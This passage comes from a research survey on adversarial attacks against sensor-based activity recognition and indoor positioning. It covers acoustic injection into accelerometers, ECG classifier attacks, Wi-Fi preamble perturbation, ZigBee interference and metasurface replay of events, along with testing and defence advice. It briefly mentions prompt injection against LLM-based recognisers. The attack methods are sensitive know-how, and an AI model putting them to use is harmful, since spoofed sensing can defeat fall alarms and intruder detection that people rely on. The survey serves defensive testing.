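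The preprint *STAR-RL* (Kurniawan, 2026) reports similar success for an attack that can alter data from several kinds of sensor at once. A controller trained by reinforcement learning chooses among four attack methods for each window of data. Its success rate on MHEALTH was 95.20%, compared with 88.60% for projected gradient descent, 69.00% for the Carlini-Wagner method and 6.00% for a one-step attack. The controller gained only 6.6 percentage points over projected gradient descent, a standard method, so a tester without it would miss little. A tester who used only the one-step attack would miss far more.

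*STAR-RL* is also meant to hide its changes in gyroscope and magnetometer readings, which are naturally noisy. Kurniawan takes the 51.35% of perturbation energy in those sensors as evidence that this works. But those sensors supply 12 of MHEALTH's 23 channels, or 52%, so if the attack used every channel, spreading the energy evenly would have given almost the same figure. The result is therefore weak evidence that a detector would miss the attack.

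All three studies have the same lead author and use the same dataset of ten people. In the two that limit the attacker to some of the sensors, an attacker who knows the model can often succeed with few channels. Other groups would need to repeat the work with more wearers before anyone relied on the exact rates.

### Getting the change into the device

These experiments edited stored data, and none included the malware that would make such edits on a real watch or phone. Ordinary apps on Android and iOS can read motion sensors through standard interfaces, but this access does not let them change the readings. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Siren Song*, note that makers of virtual-reality and augmented-reality headsets block write access to the motion sensors. An attacker would need to compromise the operating system or the sensor's own software, or control the app that passes readings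 to the model. A manufacturer can test a device by trying to alter readings at each of those points. Recognisers built on large language models can also be attacked through text. *AegisAgent* (2025) proposes a defence for them against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the model's input.

Sound can change readings without any access to the software. Most phones and watches use MEMS accelerometers, which are chips containing a tiny mass on springs. Movement displaces the mass, and the chip converts the displacement into a voltage. Sound at the pitch where the mass naturally vibrates can displace it too, so that

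measured acceleration = true acceleration + acceleration caused by sound

A well-designed accelerometer chip filters out vibration caused by sound before converting the voltage into numbers. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers and found two flaws, and many models had both. In 15 models, the filter let some of the vibration through, so the readings swung up and down. In 13, the sound overloaded the amplifier, which produced a steady false acceleration.

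The researchers used sound to make a stationary Fitbit count 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes. This is about 3,000 steps an hour, half the rate of the cheap phone-swinging devices that Sixth Tone found on sale. The steps earned 21 points on a rewards site, but the researchers did not claim the rewards. In another demonstration, a phone played a sound file that disturbed its own accelerometer, and the false readings controlled a toy car through an app that lets users steer by tilting the phone. Because the sound came from the phone's own speaker, no attacker had to be nearby.

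An attacker using sound cannot set the 384 numbers separately, as one editing a file can, but can compensate by making larger changes. In the linear example, a steady offset on one axis moves the score by the offset times the sum of that axis's 128 weights. If the weights have random signs, that sum is typically about 1.1 in size, so an offset of 0.02 g barely changes the score, while one of 1 g could reverse the label. In *WALNUT*, sound produced false signals spanning up to 1 g on chips with the amplifier flaw. A model that first subtracts each axis's average would cancel an offset lasting the whole window, but not one that starts halfway through.

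The laboratory conditions favoured the attacker, because the chips were fixed to a table 10 cm below a loudspeaker playing at about 110 decibels. When only the filter was flawed, the attacker could control digital chips for one or two seconds, less than one of Sah and Ghasemzadeh's windows, because the chips did not take readings at perfectly regular intervals. The amplifier flaw allowed control for as long as the sound played. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) adds that some chips respond on only one axis and others on all three, at different frequencies.

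The case around the chip also affects the size of the false readings. The same accelerometer gave false readings of up to 2 g in one Samsung phone and 0.4 g in another, so testing the chip alone could overstate or understate the risk to the finished product.

Researchers have since tried the method on more devices. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) examined motion sensors in a wide range of consumer products, and *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) lists self-balancing scooters, smartphones and virtual-reality headsets among the devices that researchers have attacked this way. *Siren Song* tested two newer headsets, with a speaker 5 to 10 cm away. Microsoft's HoloLens 2 responded, but Meta's Quest 3 showed no clear effect, possibly because of its case or the position of the sensor.

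Huang and colleagues measured how sound changed the HoloLens readings, then added similar errors to recordings and ran them through open-source software that tracks a headset's position. The software lost track of the position and reset it to the starting point. The same thing happened on the real headset in over 90% of trials, but only when the headset was moving, which the simulation had not shown. The attack failed below about half volume, probably because the cameras corrected the error. Fine control was also hard to achieve in practice.

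A tester can follow the same order for a watch, first measuring how the sensor responds to sound, then adding errors of that size to recordings, and finally checking the result on a person who is moving. The existing studies do not include this last step for activity recognition. The attack in *WALNUT* fooled a step counter, which is simpler than a classifier with a dozen activities. *WALNUT* also showed that a device whose chip has the filter flaw can reduce the false signal by averaging readings taken at slightly random times. This defense requires software control over when the sensor is read, and it does not fix the amplifier flaw.

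Schneier (2017), in *Acoustic Attack Against Accelerometers*, considered such attacks a minor problem for fitness trackers but a critical one for devices that act automatically. These devices include watches that can call an ambulance without the wearer's input.

### Heart signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time, and a neural network can classify the trace. Han, Hu and colleagues published an attack on such a model in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. According to the 2022 study by Kurniawan and colleagues, Han's team applied one-step and iterative gradient attacks to the raw signal, and the model misclassified the altered traces, which were indistinguishable from real ones.

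An attack on an ECG classifier needs a stricter test than the usual one for accelerometer data, because a doctor may look at the ECG after the model has classified it, and a jagged line would raise suspicion. Testers should therefore set a numerical limit on the alteration and also show altered and unaltered traces to clinicians who do not know which is which. They should count successes separately for each diagnosis, since hiding a dangerous rhythm and inventing one lead to different treatment. The attack on the ECG channels in MHEALTH is not evidence about diagnosis, because the attacked model uses them to recognise activities such as walking and cycling.

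Han and colleagues changed the data directly. Other researchers have interfered with medical hardware, where the target is a control system that may not include a learned model. Trippel and colleagues cite Foo Kune and colleagues, who used electromagnetic interference to inject false signals into the circuits of implantable heart devices, which let them control pacing and defibrillation shocks. One of the accelerometers that failed in *WALNUT* is typically used in pacemakers and nerve stimulators. Trippel and colleagues tested the chip on a bench rather than in a patient, so body tissue and the implant's case and software could all change the result.

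### A phone that disturbs its own sensors

Phone owners can use perturbations to protect their privacy. *Privacy on the Fly* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stops apps from using motion data to infer whether the owner is male or female, or a child or an adult, while leaving the data good enough to count steps. Help Net Security reported on the system in *Protecting mobile privacy in real time with predictive adversarial defense*.

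Most earlier methods can alter a recording only once it is complete, which is too late for an app that reads the sensors live. Song and colleagues train a network that uses the last 15 seconds of data to produce perturbations for the next five. The phone adds them to new readings as they arrive. Computing them takes 0.00036 seconds, and the network occupies 0.365 megabytes.

The perturbation budget for each sensor axis is the smallest of three values: 5% of the average reading, 5% of the standard deviation, and the natural variation measured while people used a phone fixed to a table. Training rewards perturbations that make known inference models give the wrong answer. Because an app may start a window at any moment, training also checks windows that overlap two successive perturbations.

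Song and colleagues measure success as the share of initially correct inferences that become wrong. Success was 40.11% for gender, in a dataset of 24 people, and about 45% for age group, in a dataset of 1,875. Against three gender models with architectures not used in training, it fell to 29–37%. They also report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a model's false positive and false negative rates are equal. It rose from 8.30% to 41.65% for gender and from 7.56% to 46.22% for age group. Guessing between two groups would give 50%.

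| Ordinary use of the data | Original data | With the perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Steps counted | 7,916 | 7,937 |
| Equal error rate of activity recognition | 5.08% | 6.57% |

The step count changed by only 0.3%, although missed steps and falsely counted steps can cancel out in the total. Help Net Security described the change in activity recognition as less than two percent. The error rate rose by 1.49 percentage points, a 29% increase over the original rate. A fitness app could probably tolerate that, but a medical app would need a separate test of the activities that trigger an alert.

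An app developer could try to get around the privacy protection in two ways. The inference models were not trained on perturbed data, but a developer could run the protection on test phones whose users' gender is known, then retrain a model on the output. This would show whether the perturbations remove the information or only hide it from existing models. A developer could also combine many guesses about the same person. If each five-second guess were wrong 41.65% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 guesses would be right about 95% of the time, after less than nine minutes of movement. Errors for one person are probably not independent, so the real accuracy could be much lower.

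## Testing activity recognition from radio signals

An attacker who wants to change a watch's readings has to compromise the watch or aim sound at it. Radio sensing is more exposed, because anyone within range can transmit on the same frequencies or place a reflecting object in the room. But the attacker has less control, since walls, furniture and the receiver's electronics alter a signal before it reaches the model. Researchers have attacked radio-based activity recognition by editing stored channel state information (CSI), by transmitting perturbations and by reproducing the reflections of real events. Success rates differ widely between these methods.

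### How a moving body changes CSI

CSI is the sum of a signal's direct and reflected paths, so it stays steady in an empty room. When somebody walks through, the path that reflects off their body changes length. Each time it changes by one wavelength, the reflection goes through one cycle of strengthening and weakening the total. At 5 GHz, where the wavelength is 6 cm, a path that grows by 1.5 metres a second produces 25 cycles a second. Breathing produces one slow ripple per breath. Arms and legs move at different speeds from the trunk, so walking produces several frequencies at once.

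In the typical process that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe, the receiver estimates the CSI, then software corrects phase errors from the receiver's electronics, filters out noise and puts the values on a common scale. Some systems then compute a Doppler spectrogram, which shows how much energy the signal has at each cycle frequency over time. A neural network takes either the spectrogram or the cleaned CSI and scores each activity. It might learn, for example, to associate a burst of fast cycles followed by near stillness with a fall.

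### Edited recordings

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes of University College London built a benchmark of attacks on five network designs, using four datasets. Two datasets are labelled with people's activities and two with their identities.

| Dataset | Where the data come from | Labels | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-Fi activity | A laboratory, one type of receiver | 6 activities | 1,200 |
| NTU-Fi identity | A laboratory, one type of receiver | 14 people | 840 |
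| CSI-Bench activity | Everyday settings, many types of device | 5 activities | 22,636 |
| CSI-Bench identity | Everyday settings, many types of device | 5 people | 11,485 |

The simplest design, the MLP, processes a window as one long list of numbers. LeNet and ResNet18 detect local patterns, BiLSTM processes the window as a sequence in both directions, and TimeSformer is a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. The main attack was white-box projected gradient descent with an automatically adjusted step size. It took 100 steps from each of five random starting points and changed the CSI after the receiver had extracted it.

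| Perturbation below the signal | NTU-Fi activity | CSI-Bench activity | NTU-Fi identity | CSI-Bench identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 3.0% | 13.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 20 dB | 34.5% | 47.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 dB | 58.9% | 59.2% | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| 5 dB | 64.8% | 69.4% | 17.6% | 13.4% |

Each success rate is an average over the five designs, with and without the physical constraints described below. The lowest success rates for activity recognition may reflect no real attacks, since the paper's definition of success can include mistakes that the models make anyway. The models' F1 scores, which measure accuracy by balancing missed and false detections, suggest that they get about 3% of NTU-Fi windows and 13% of CSI-Bench windows wrong without an attack, almost exactly the same as the success rates at 40 dB. The match could be a coincidence, because success rates varied widely between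 settings.

The physical constraints smooth each perturbation so that it resembles real interference, which reduces what the attacker can do with the same energy. A further penalty discourages perturbations that make the data look statistically unusual. Averaged over all four budgets, the constraints cut attack success from 75.4% to 19.3% on CSI-Bench activity and from 53.5% to 27.1% on NTU-Fi activity. They also made attacks slower to compute. Against BiLSTM on CSI-Bench, the time per window rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds while success fell from 98.4% to 30.3%. LeNet remained more vulnerable than average, failing on 51.2% of NTU-Fi activity windows under constrained attack.

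These constraints are digital approximations of physics, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes did not check them against transmitted attacks. They could be too loose, because a smooth perturbation may still be impossible to deliver through a real room. They could also be too strict. Anybody can use a cheap radio to interfere with one tenth of a Wi-Fi channel, but this produces a sharp edge in frequency that the constraints would smooth away. The constraints don't apply to malware that edits the CSI on the device, so 75.4% is the better guide for that attack.

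Identity recognition looks much safer than activity recognition in the table, and the paper concludes that it is inherently resistant, but the gap may come from the attackers' goals rather than the tasks. For activity, the researchers counted any wrong answer as a success, while for identity the attacker had to make the model output a chosen person. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's wearable tests showed that targeted attacks can be much harder. The identity attacks also appear to have been too weak. On CSI-Bench, they succeeded more often with the constraints (5.4%) than without them (2.2%). An unconstrained attacker can use any constrained perturbation, so a thorough search would have done at least as well without the constraints.

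Attackers without access to the target model had little success. When the researchers computed perturbations on one model design and applied them to another, the highest average success rate was 22.1%, on CSI-Bench activity at the 5 dB budget. With constraints on the perturbations, the average over all budgets was 5.0% on CSI-Bench activity and 3.5% on NTU-Fi activity. Even these attackers had an advantage, because both models were trained on the same dataset.

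Universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every input, suit a radio attacker because the attacker does not know in advance what the person will do. At 10 dB, with one perturbation per model, unconstrained perturbations caused errors in 72.3% of CSI-Bench activity windows and constrained ones in 20.5%. The figures for NTU-Fi were 59.1% and 30.3%. The benchmark classifies these as black-box attacks, but the search for a perturbation uses a model's gradients. An attacker without access to the model would need a surrogate and would probably do worse.

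The MLP was the hardest design to attack in the white-box tests. On NTU-Fi activity, attacks against it succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, compared with 60.6% for TimeSformer. But universal perturbations on CSI-Bench activity succeeded against it 46.4% of the time, the same as the average for all five designs. The MLP takes an estimated 1.12 milliseconds to process an NTU-Fi activity window on a small device, compared with 446 for LeNet. However, it needs over three times as much memory as LeNet, so a manufacturer may have to store its parameters at lower precision. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes warn that this compression could weaken the model, so the attack tests should use the compressed version.

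### Two defences on the benchmark

The researchers tried adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Smoothing trains a model on noisy data, then classifies many noisy copies of each new input and returns the most common label. It guarantees mathematically that no perturbation smaller than a certain radius can change the answer. The training for both defences used perturbations or noise 20 dB below the signal. The test attack was 10 dB below the signal, so its amplitude was about three times that used in training.

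| Accuracy | NTU-Fi activity | CSI-Bench activity | NTU-Fi identity | CSI-Bench identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no attack | 95.2% | 84.4% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 36.3% | 9.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Smoothing, no attack | 93.7% | 77.8% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Smoothing, under attack | 28.6% | 22.5% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| Smoothing, guaranteed | 82.1% | 39.1% | 82.5% | 86.1% |

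With either defence, the activity recogniser was unusable on CSI-Bench, where guessing among five activities would be right 20% of the time. Identity accuracy was higher under attack than without one, which suggests that the figures under attack measure how often the attacker failed to obtain the chosen identity, not how often the model was correct.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes consider smoothing the stronger defence overall, partly because of its guarantee. But the guarantee covers only tiny perturbations, with an average radius of 0.59 on NTU-Fi activity. If the software scales each of the 85,500 values in a window to a standard deviation of one, the whole window has a length of about 292 and a 10 dB perturbation about 92. The average radius would then be less than 1% of the tested attack's length, which would explain how guaranteed accuracy can be 82.1% when accuracy under attack is 28.6%.

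### Altered preambles and radio interference

An attacker who controls the router can change CSI without touching the device that measures it. The pilot symbols are in the preamble, the opening part of every Wi-Fi packet. To estimate the channel, the receiver divides the pilot that arrives by the pilot it expects:

estimated channel = received pilot ÷ expected pilot

If the true channel on one subcarrier is H and the router transmits αx instead of the expected pilot x, the receiver gets αHx and estimates the channel as αH. This estimate alone does not show whether the router or a person caused the change.

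Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, used this relationship to choose a set of factors for each activity they wanted the model to report. They optimised the factors over many recorded channels, with simulated changes in the room and hardware noise, so that one set would work whatever the person was doing. They transmitted the altered preambles in an apartment, in an office and on a balcony while volunteers performed six activities, such as sitting, squatting and walking. The model, which was 96.57% accurate without an attack, gave the attacker's chosen label for 90.47% of the altered samples. Packet loss rose only from 14.24% to 16.23%, so a user would be unlikely to notice.

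When applied to a model that identifies users, the same method made the model output the attacker's chosen identity 83.83% of the time. This is further reason to doubt the benchmark's conclusion that user identification is resistant to attack, although the models and data were different.

Those results are for an attacker who has a copy of the model. When Li and colleagues computed the factors on a model trained on data from different people, success fell to 65.98%. It fell to 49.05% against a convolutional network with a different number of layers, 27.17% against a recurrent network and 20.01% against a transformer, which is close to the rate for guessing among six activities. A tester should also check how the software scales its inputs, because a factor that stays constant throughout a window cancels out if the software divides each subcarrier's amplitude by its average over that window.

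An attacker can interfere with Wi-Fi activity recognition without access to the router. In *IS-WARS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this with ZigBee, a low-power radio protocol for smart-home devices that shares the 2.4 GHz band with Wi-Fi. A Wi-Fi receiver cannot decode ZigBee packets, so their energy ends up in its channel estimate. One ZigBee channel covers only a tenth of a Wi-Fi channel, but an attacker can use several. The attacker adjusts the transmitter's power and position, or walks with it to create a false Doppler shift.

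In tests by Huang and colleagues, stronger interference changed the CSI more, up to a level of −9 dBm. Above that level, the effect shrank because the Wi-Fi transmitter waited for a clear channel or the receiver discarded damaged packets. Below it, Wi-Fi traffic slowed only slightly. The interference also made the Doppler pattern of clapping much more like that of pushing and pulling. The attacker could not control individual subcarriers, so the attack is better suited to confusing a recogniser than to making it output a particular label.

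Researchers have also studied perturbations that an attacker can prepare in advance. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024) describes universal perturbations designed to survive timing errors and distortion on the way to the receiver, and tests them on user authentication and breathing monitoring. In *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on millimetre-wave sensing, which uses much shorter wavelengths than ordinary Wi-Fi. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 mm, so a 2.5 mm change in path length reverses the phase. A 2023 version of their attack required knowledge of the model and its input window. It changed the data digitally, so it does not show that the perturbations would survive transmission. Researchers have also attacked radio positioning over the air. Singha, Bi and colleagues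 (2024) studied poisoned labels in millimetre-wave data in *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*.

### A router that hides its owner's movements

Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition*, used altered preambles as a defence for people at home. Their system, GRAW, runs on a router and is designed to stop a connected device from recognising people's activities without their consent. The router has no information about which model the device uses, how often it samples the CSI or when its windows begin.

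Before deployment, the researchers train a surrogate on labelled CSI recordings and use a one-step gradient attack to compute a perturbation for each recorded activity. The attack requires the whole recording, which a live router does not have. They therefore train a second network, the generator, to produce similar perturbations from only the five most recent CSI measurements. They train a third network to distinguish the generator's output from the original perturbations, and train the generator to make that network misclassify its output.

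In use, the router repeats four steps up to 50 times a second:

1. It estimates the channel from a packet that the device has sent. Radio channels are the same in both directions, so this estimate also describes the channel to the device, provided that little time has passed.
2. The generator computes a perturbation from the latest measurements.
3. The router adjusts the perturbation for multiple antennas. One preamble reaches all the device's antennas, so the router cannot change each antenna's CSI separately and uses the closest change it can make.
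4. It scales the perturbation to a chosen strength and adds it to the preamble, leaving the rest of the packet unchanged.

Kim and colleagues measure a perturbation's strength as its average amplitude relative to the preamble's. At −4 dB, the perturbation has 63% of the preamble's amplitude (10^(−4/20)) and about 40% of its energy. This is a large change, slightly stronger than the largest budget in the University College London benchmark. The comparison is only approximate, because the benchmark measured its perturbations after processing and GRAW's ratio covers only the preamble.

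The team defined the attack success ratio as the share of a model's original accuracy that the attack removes. For example, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 45% is a ratio of 50%. The team tested seven models, including a random forest, a convolutional network and a transformer, on data from five environments. GRAW was the only transmitted attack in the comparison that reduced all seven models to the accuracy of guessing.

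Most of those results come from applying the perturbations to recorded channels. The live trial used two software-defined radios, research devices that let the user control the transmitted signal directly. At −4 dB, GRAW cut the recogniser's accuracy by more than half while 99.7% of packets arrived correctly. At −3 dB, the share of packets arriving correctly was 96.3%. GRAW needed −2 dB to reduce the recogniser to guessing. Computing each perturbation took 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds available.

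The term "zero-knowledge" is slightly overstated, because the system needs labelled recordings of the activities it is meant to hide, and Kim and colleagues expect users to switch it on and share the timing of their activities. They did test GRAW with a surrogate trained where obstacles blocked the direct path and used where the path was clear, and it removed 75% of the accuracy at −3 dB.

The average also leaves out differences between activities that matter for privacy and safety. At −3 dB, one model's accuracy on falls dropped almost to zero, while its accuracy on running dropped far less. A snooping device could therefore still detect running, while a fall detector the household wanted to keep would miss nearly every fall. Kim and colleagues leave protecting wanted sensing to future work. They also tested two defences that a snooping device might use. GRAW outperformed the other transmitted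 attacks against adversarial training, but filtering the CSI down to its main patterns of variation weakened GRAW considerably.

The researchers say ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not let software alter preambles, even with open-source router firmware. This makes GRAW hard to deploy without chip makers' help. It also weakens the threat model of Li and colleagues, who suggest an attacker could hide preamble changes in a customised firmware update. An attacker who can replace a router with a software-defined radio avoids this obstacle.

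### Copying the reflections of a real event

Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, used a reflector instead of a transmitter. The reflector was a metasurface, a flat board covered with small elements whose reflections software can control. It measured 36 by 25 cm, and each of its 256 elements could either leave the reflected wave's phase unchanged or reverse it.

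The attacker first records the CSI of a genuine event, such as somebody walking. A neural network learns how different settings of the board change the channel, and a search finds the setting that best reproduces each moment of the recording. The board then plays the settings in order. If the room is still, the attack aims for

steady paths + board's reflections ≈ steady paths + walking person's reflections

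Training the network from scratch required about 30,000 measurements, which would take about 65 minutes at the laboratory's rate of 0.13 seconds per measurement. After a small change to the equipment's position, an already trained network needed fewer than 1,000 measurements.

An ordinary evasion attack keeps the measurement close to the true one and exploits an error in the model, so it would fail against a perfect classifier. An attack that exactly reproduces the measurement of a real event would fool even a perfect classifier, because the measurement is its only input. Adversarial training cannot prevent this, and neither can a detector that uses only the same channel state information (CSI).

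RISiren, an earlier metasurface attack, switches between two settings to imitate the Doppler pattern of an event. Kortz and colleagues reproduced it and found that it leaves a rectangular pattern in the raw CSI that natural movement does not produce. Their own attack copied events more closely in both the Doppler pattern and the raw CSI, though not perfectly, and the quality of the copies depended on how the attacker learned the metasurface's effect.

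| Attacker | How the attacker learns the board's effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest partner | Controls the transmitter and measures the channel directly | Close copies of walking, clapping and sitting down, at one frequency and antenna pair |
| Eavesdropper | Overhears beamforming feedback | False breathing rates of 9.8 to 10.2 a minute, for a target of 10.0 |
| Replica builder | Buys the same devices and recreates the setup elsewhere | 34.0% of copied activities received the intended label |
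| Owner of a hidden antenna | Puts an antenna where it mirrors the victim's position | 58.0% of copied activities received the intended label |
| Object cloner | Visits once to measure how an object reflects radio waves | Each clone was closer to its own object than to the others |

The eavesdropper succeeds because Wi-Fi devices send beamforming feedback unencrypted. This feedback reports the channel a device has measured, so that the other device can aim its signal. Some sensing systems also use it to detect breathing or movement. A nearby attacker can receive the same reports, see how each setting of the board changes them, and then make the legitimate device's reports indicate a person who is not there. The false breathing fooled three published methods, although the researchers had not designed it for any of them. They tested only one breathing rate.

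The 34.0% and 58.0% results come from a classifier that distinguishes five activities, so guessing would score 20%. It was trained only on genuine recordings and labelled 92.0% of new genuine recordings correctly. When the researchers shuffled the hidden-antenna copies in time before playing them, the score fell to 19.3%, which shows that the classifier was responding to the copied movement. The replica builder did worse partly because the classifier labelled only 46.7% of the attacker's own genuine recordings correctly.

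Most of the wrong answers were "clapping" or "walking". Kortz and colleagues think small errors in the copy vary from packet to packet and look like fast movement, which hides slow activities such as sitting down. This bias would help an attacker who wants to trigger an intruder alarm. The study did not test falls, so it does not show how often a copied fall would summon an ambulance.

The attack also assumes that the room stays still after the attacker measures it. Moving a chair or walking past changes the signal paths and makes the prepared settings out of date, and only dishonest partners and eavesdroppers can keep measuring and update them. The method is therefore much better at faking an event in an empty room than at hiding a real one. A person who has fallen and cannot move may be an exception. If a detector confirms falls by checking for stillness, false movement afterwards might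 cancel the alarm. A manufacturer could test this by playing copied movements while a volunteer lies on the floor.

### Countermeasures and the benchmark's limits

Encrypting the beamforming feedback would stop the eavesdropper, and randomly changing how the router aims its signals would make a replica less useful. Neither would stop the object cloner, who needs no knowledge of the sensing system. Kortz and colleagues also suggest keeping the equipment where an attacker cannot place a board, switching to frequencies outside the board's range, and checking that several radio links agree. Their laboratory results support using more links. One setting of the board must match every link at once, and perfect copies became harder to make as the researchers added antennas, widened the frequency band or reduced the noise.

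Detectors that look for crafted perturbations address a different attack. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, in *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, extract the noise from a CSI window, shuffle it and measure how far the classifier's internal features move. The features move little if the noise is ordinary, but a long way if it is a crafted perturbation, because shuffling destroys the pattern that made it work. In tests that included adaptive attacks, the detector scored 0.93 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of clean and attacked inputs. However, a copied event contains no crafted pattern. Its errors come from an imperfect reflector, so the detector would probably treat them as ordinary noise. The same limit applies to defences such as SecureSense that harden the recogniser against perturbations.

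Gopalakrishnan and Hailes cite the benchmark's fall from 75.4% to 19.3% to conclude that unconstrained tests greatly overstate the danger from transmitted attacks. Their evidence supports this for attackers who add a small, precise pattern to the CSI, but not for those who use a metasurface. Making an empty room look like one with a person walking through it changes almost all the variation in the signal. The copied event also varies smoothly over time and frequency, as a real one does, so it would pass checks based on the benchmark's constraints.

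The 19.3% is therefore not an upper limit on what radio attackers can achieve, although the metasurface attack requires steps that the benchmark's attacker avoids: recording a suitable event, putting a board near the equipment and waiting for the room to be still. A carer with a key could do this, though a stranger in the street would struggle to. A manufacturer that uses Wi-Fi sensing for alarms needs separate tests for malware on the device, a compromised router and a reflector in the room.

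### The standard and products on sale

Until recently, Wi-Fi standards did not explicitly support sensing, and researchers had to modify drivers or firmware to obtain CSI. In September 2025, the IEEE published the 802.11bf amendment, which, according to Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, defines how devices take sensing measurements so that equipment from different manufacturers can work together. Companies were selling Wi-Fi sensing products before the amendment was published. Kortz and colleagues note that these include home security systems, and Comcast offers its motion detection to broadband customers.

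The experiments on altered preambles and copied events used research classifiers, some of them running on shop-bought Wi-Fi hardware. Their success rates do not apply directly to commercial products, which may combine several radio links or wait for repeated detections before acting. Using the same measurements across tests could make some attacks easier to practise on purchased equipment, but it would also let manufacturers compare results between products.

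A single manufacturer cannot simply encrypt beamforming feedback, because routers and phones from other companies have to read it. A product that relies on this feedback can instead require confirmation from a door contact or an infrared motion sensor before it calls for help about an intruder. For falls, waiting for a second sensor could delay a genuine call, so the product could ring the resident first and call for help if nobody answers.

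## Testing indoor positioning

Unlike an activity recogniser, which returns a label, a positioning system returns a location, so a tester can measure the effect of an attack in metres. How much error matters depends on the use. An error of two metres may put a nurse's phone in the wrong hospital room, while a shopping-centre map would probably still show the right shop.

### Redundancy in a fingerprint

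Suppose a surveyor has recorded three transmitters at two places.

| Place | First transmitter | Second transmitter | Third transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 dBm | −70 dBm | −60 dBm |
| B | −60 dBm | −60 dBm | −60 dBm |

A nearest-neighbour system compares a phone's readings with each record, squares the differences, adds them and returns the place with the smaller total. A phone at A with exactly A's readings has a total of 0 for A and 10² + 10² = 200 for B. If an attacker weakens the first transmitter by x dB, the totals become

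A: x²

B: (10 − x)² + 100

The system returns B when A's total is larger than B's, which happens when x exceeds 10 dB. The third transmitter makes no difference because its signal is equally strong at both places.

If the signals from three more transmitters each differed by 10 dB between the places, B's total would rise by 300, and the drop would have to exceed 25 dB. In general, the drop must exceed D² / (2d), where D² is the sum of the squared differences between the two records and d is the difference for the attacked transmitter.

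Redundancy therefore helps against an attacker who controls one transmitter, but not against one who can change all the readings. Moving each of the five useful readings towards B by just over 5 dB is enough to make the system place the phone at B, and the same shift would work with fifty. Unplugging a transmitter can also defeat a small amount of redundancy. If the system records a missing signal as −100 dBm, unplugging the first transmitter lowers its reading by 50 dB, and the system needs more than ten useful transmitters to keep placing the phone at A.

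A system can limit the damage by capping the difference that any one transmitter contributes. With a cap of 10 dB and five useful transmitters, A's total cannot rise above 100 and B's cannot fall below 400, whatever happens to the first transmitter. The cap reduces accuracy somewhat when a large difference is genuine.

### Phones that locate themselves and networks that locate phones

In the example, the phone measures the transmitters and can work out its own position. An attacker has to change the signals the phone receives, the records it uses or its software. In other systems, access points measure the phone's signal and the network computes the position. Huang, Gönültaş and colleagues point out in *Attacking and Defending Deep-Learning-Based Off-Device Wireless Positioning Systems* (2022) that the network can do this without the user's consent, and that anybody within range can measure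 the same signal.

Who can attack depends on this difference. When the network computes the position, the phone's owner controls the signal the network measures and can alter it without breaking into anything. The owner might want to get past a geofence, which admits only devices inside a certain area, or to avoid being tracked.

### Edited signal strengths

Editing stored signal readings is the easiest attack to run in a laboratory but the hardest to carry out in a building. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Floor Classification and Indoor Localization*, Patil, Wang and colleagues (2021) edited readings from 520 access points in three campus buildings, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The model's mean error rose from 11.83 m without an attack to 170.41 m under a one-step attack and 207.70 m under projected gradient descent. The one-step attack also reduced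 the accuracy of a separate model that identified the building and floor from 81% to 5.9%.

The 520 access points gave no protection because the attacker could change every reading. The changes were also small. The budget of 0.02 equals about 2 dB if the software scales readings linearly from −109 dBm (the dataset's code for no signal) to 0 dBm.

Some of these changes would be easy to catch. Raising a missing access point by 2 dB gives −107 dBm, but the weakest real reading in the data is −104 dBm, so a phone could never report that value. Checking for impossible readings would stop the attacker from altering missing access points. An error of 200 m is also suspicious when readings are taken a second apart, since nobody walks that fast. A tester should also measure how far an attack can move the estimate when the system rejects impossible readings and speeds.

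### FooLoc and multiplied signals

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting*, built FooLoc, an attack by a device on the access point that locates it. As with the altered preambles used against activity recognition, multiplying the pilot on subcarrier k by a factor γₖ changes the access point's channel estimate from hₖ to

γₖ × hₖ

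An attacker who edits stored data can add a different amount to every number, but a transmitting device with one antenna can only multiply the signal at all the access point's antennas by the same factor. Suppose two antennas would measure amplitudes of 2.0 and 1.0 on one subcarrier. A factor of 1.1 changes them to 2.2 and 1.1, and no factor can raise one while lowering the other. Xiao and colleagues therefore reject the additive perturbations that Patil and colleagues used to model a transmitted attack.

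The device multiplies the rest of the packet by the same factors. When the access point divides the received message by its estimate of the channel, the factors cancel:

(hₖ × γₖ × message) ÷ (γₖ × hₖ) = message

The access point decodes the packet normally, but its positioning model receives false data. FooLoc keeps the factor for each subcarrier between 0.85 and 1.15, a change of at most 1.4 dB, and avoids large jumps between neighbouring subcarriers.

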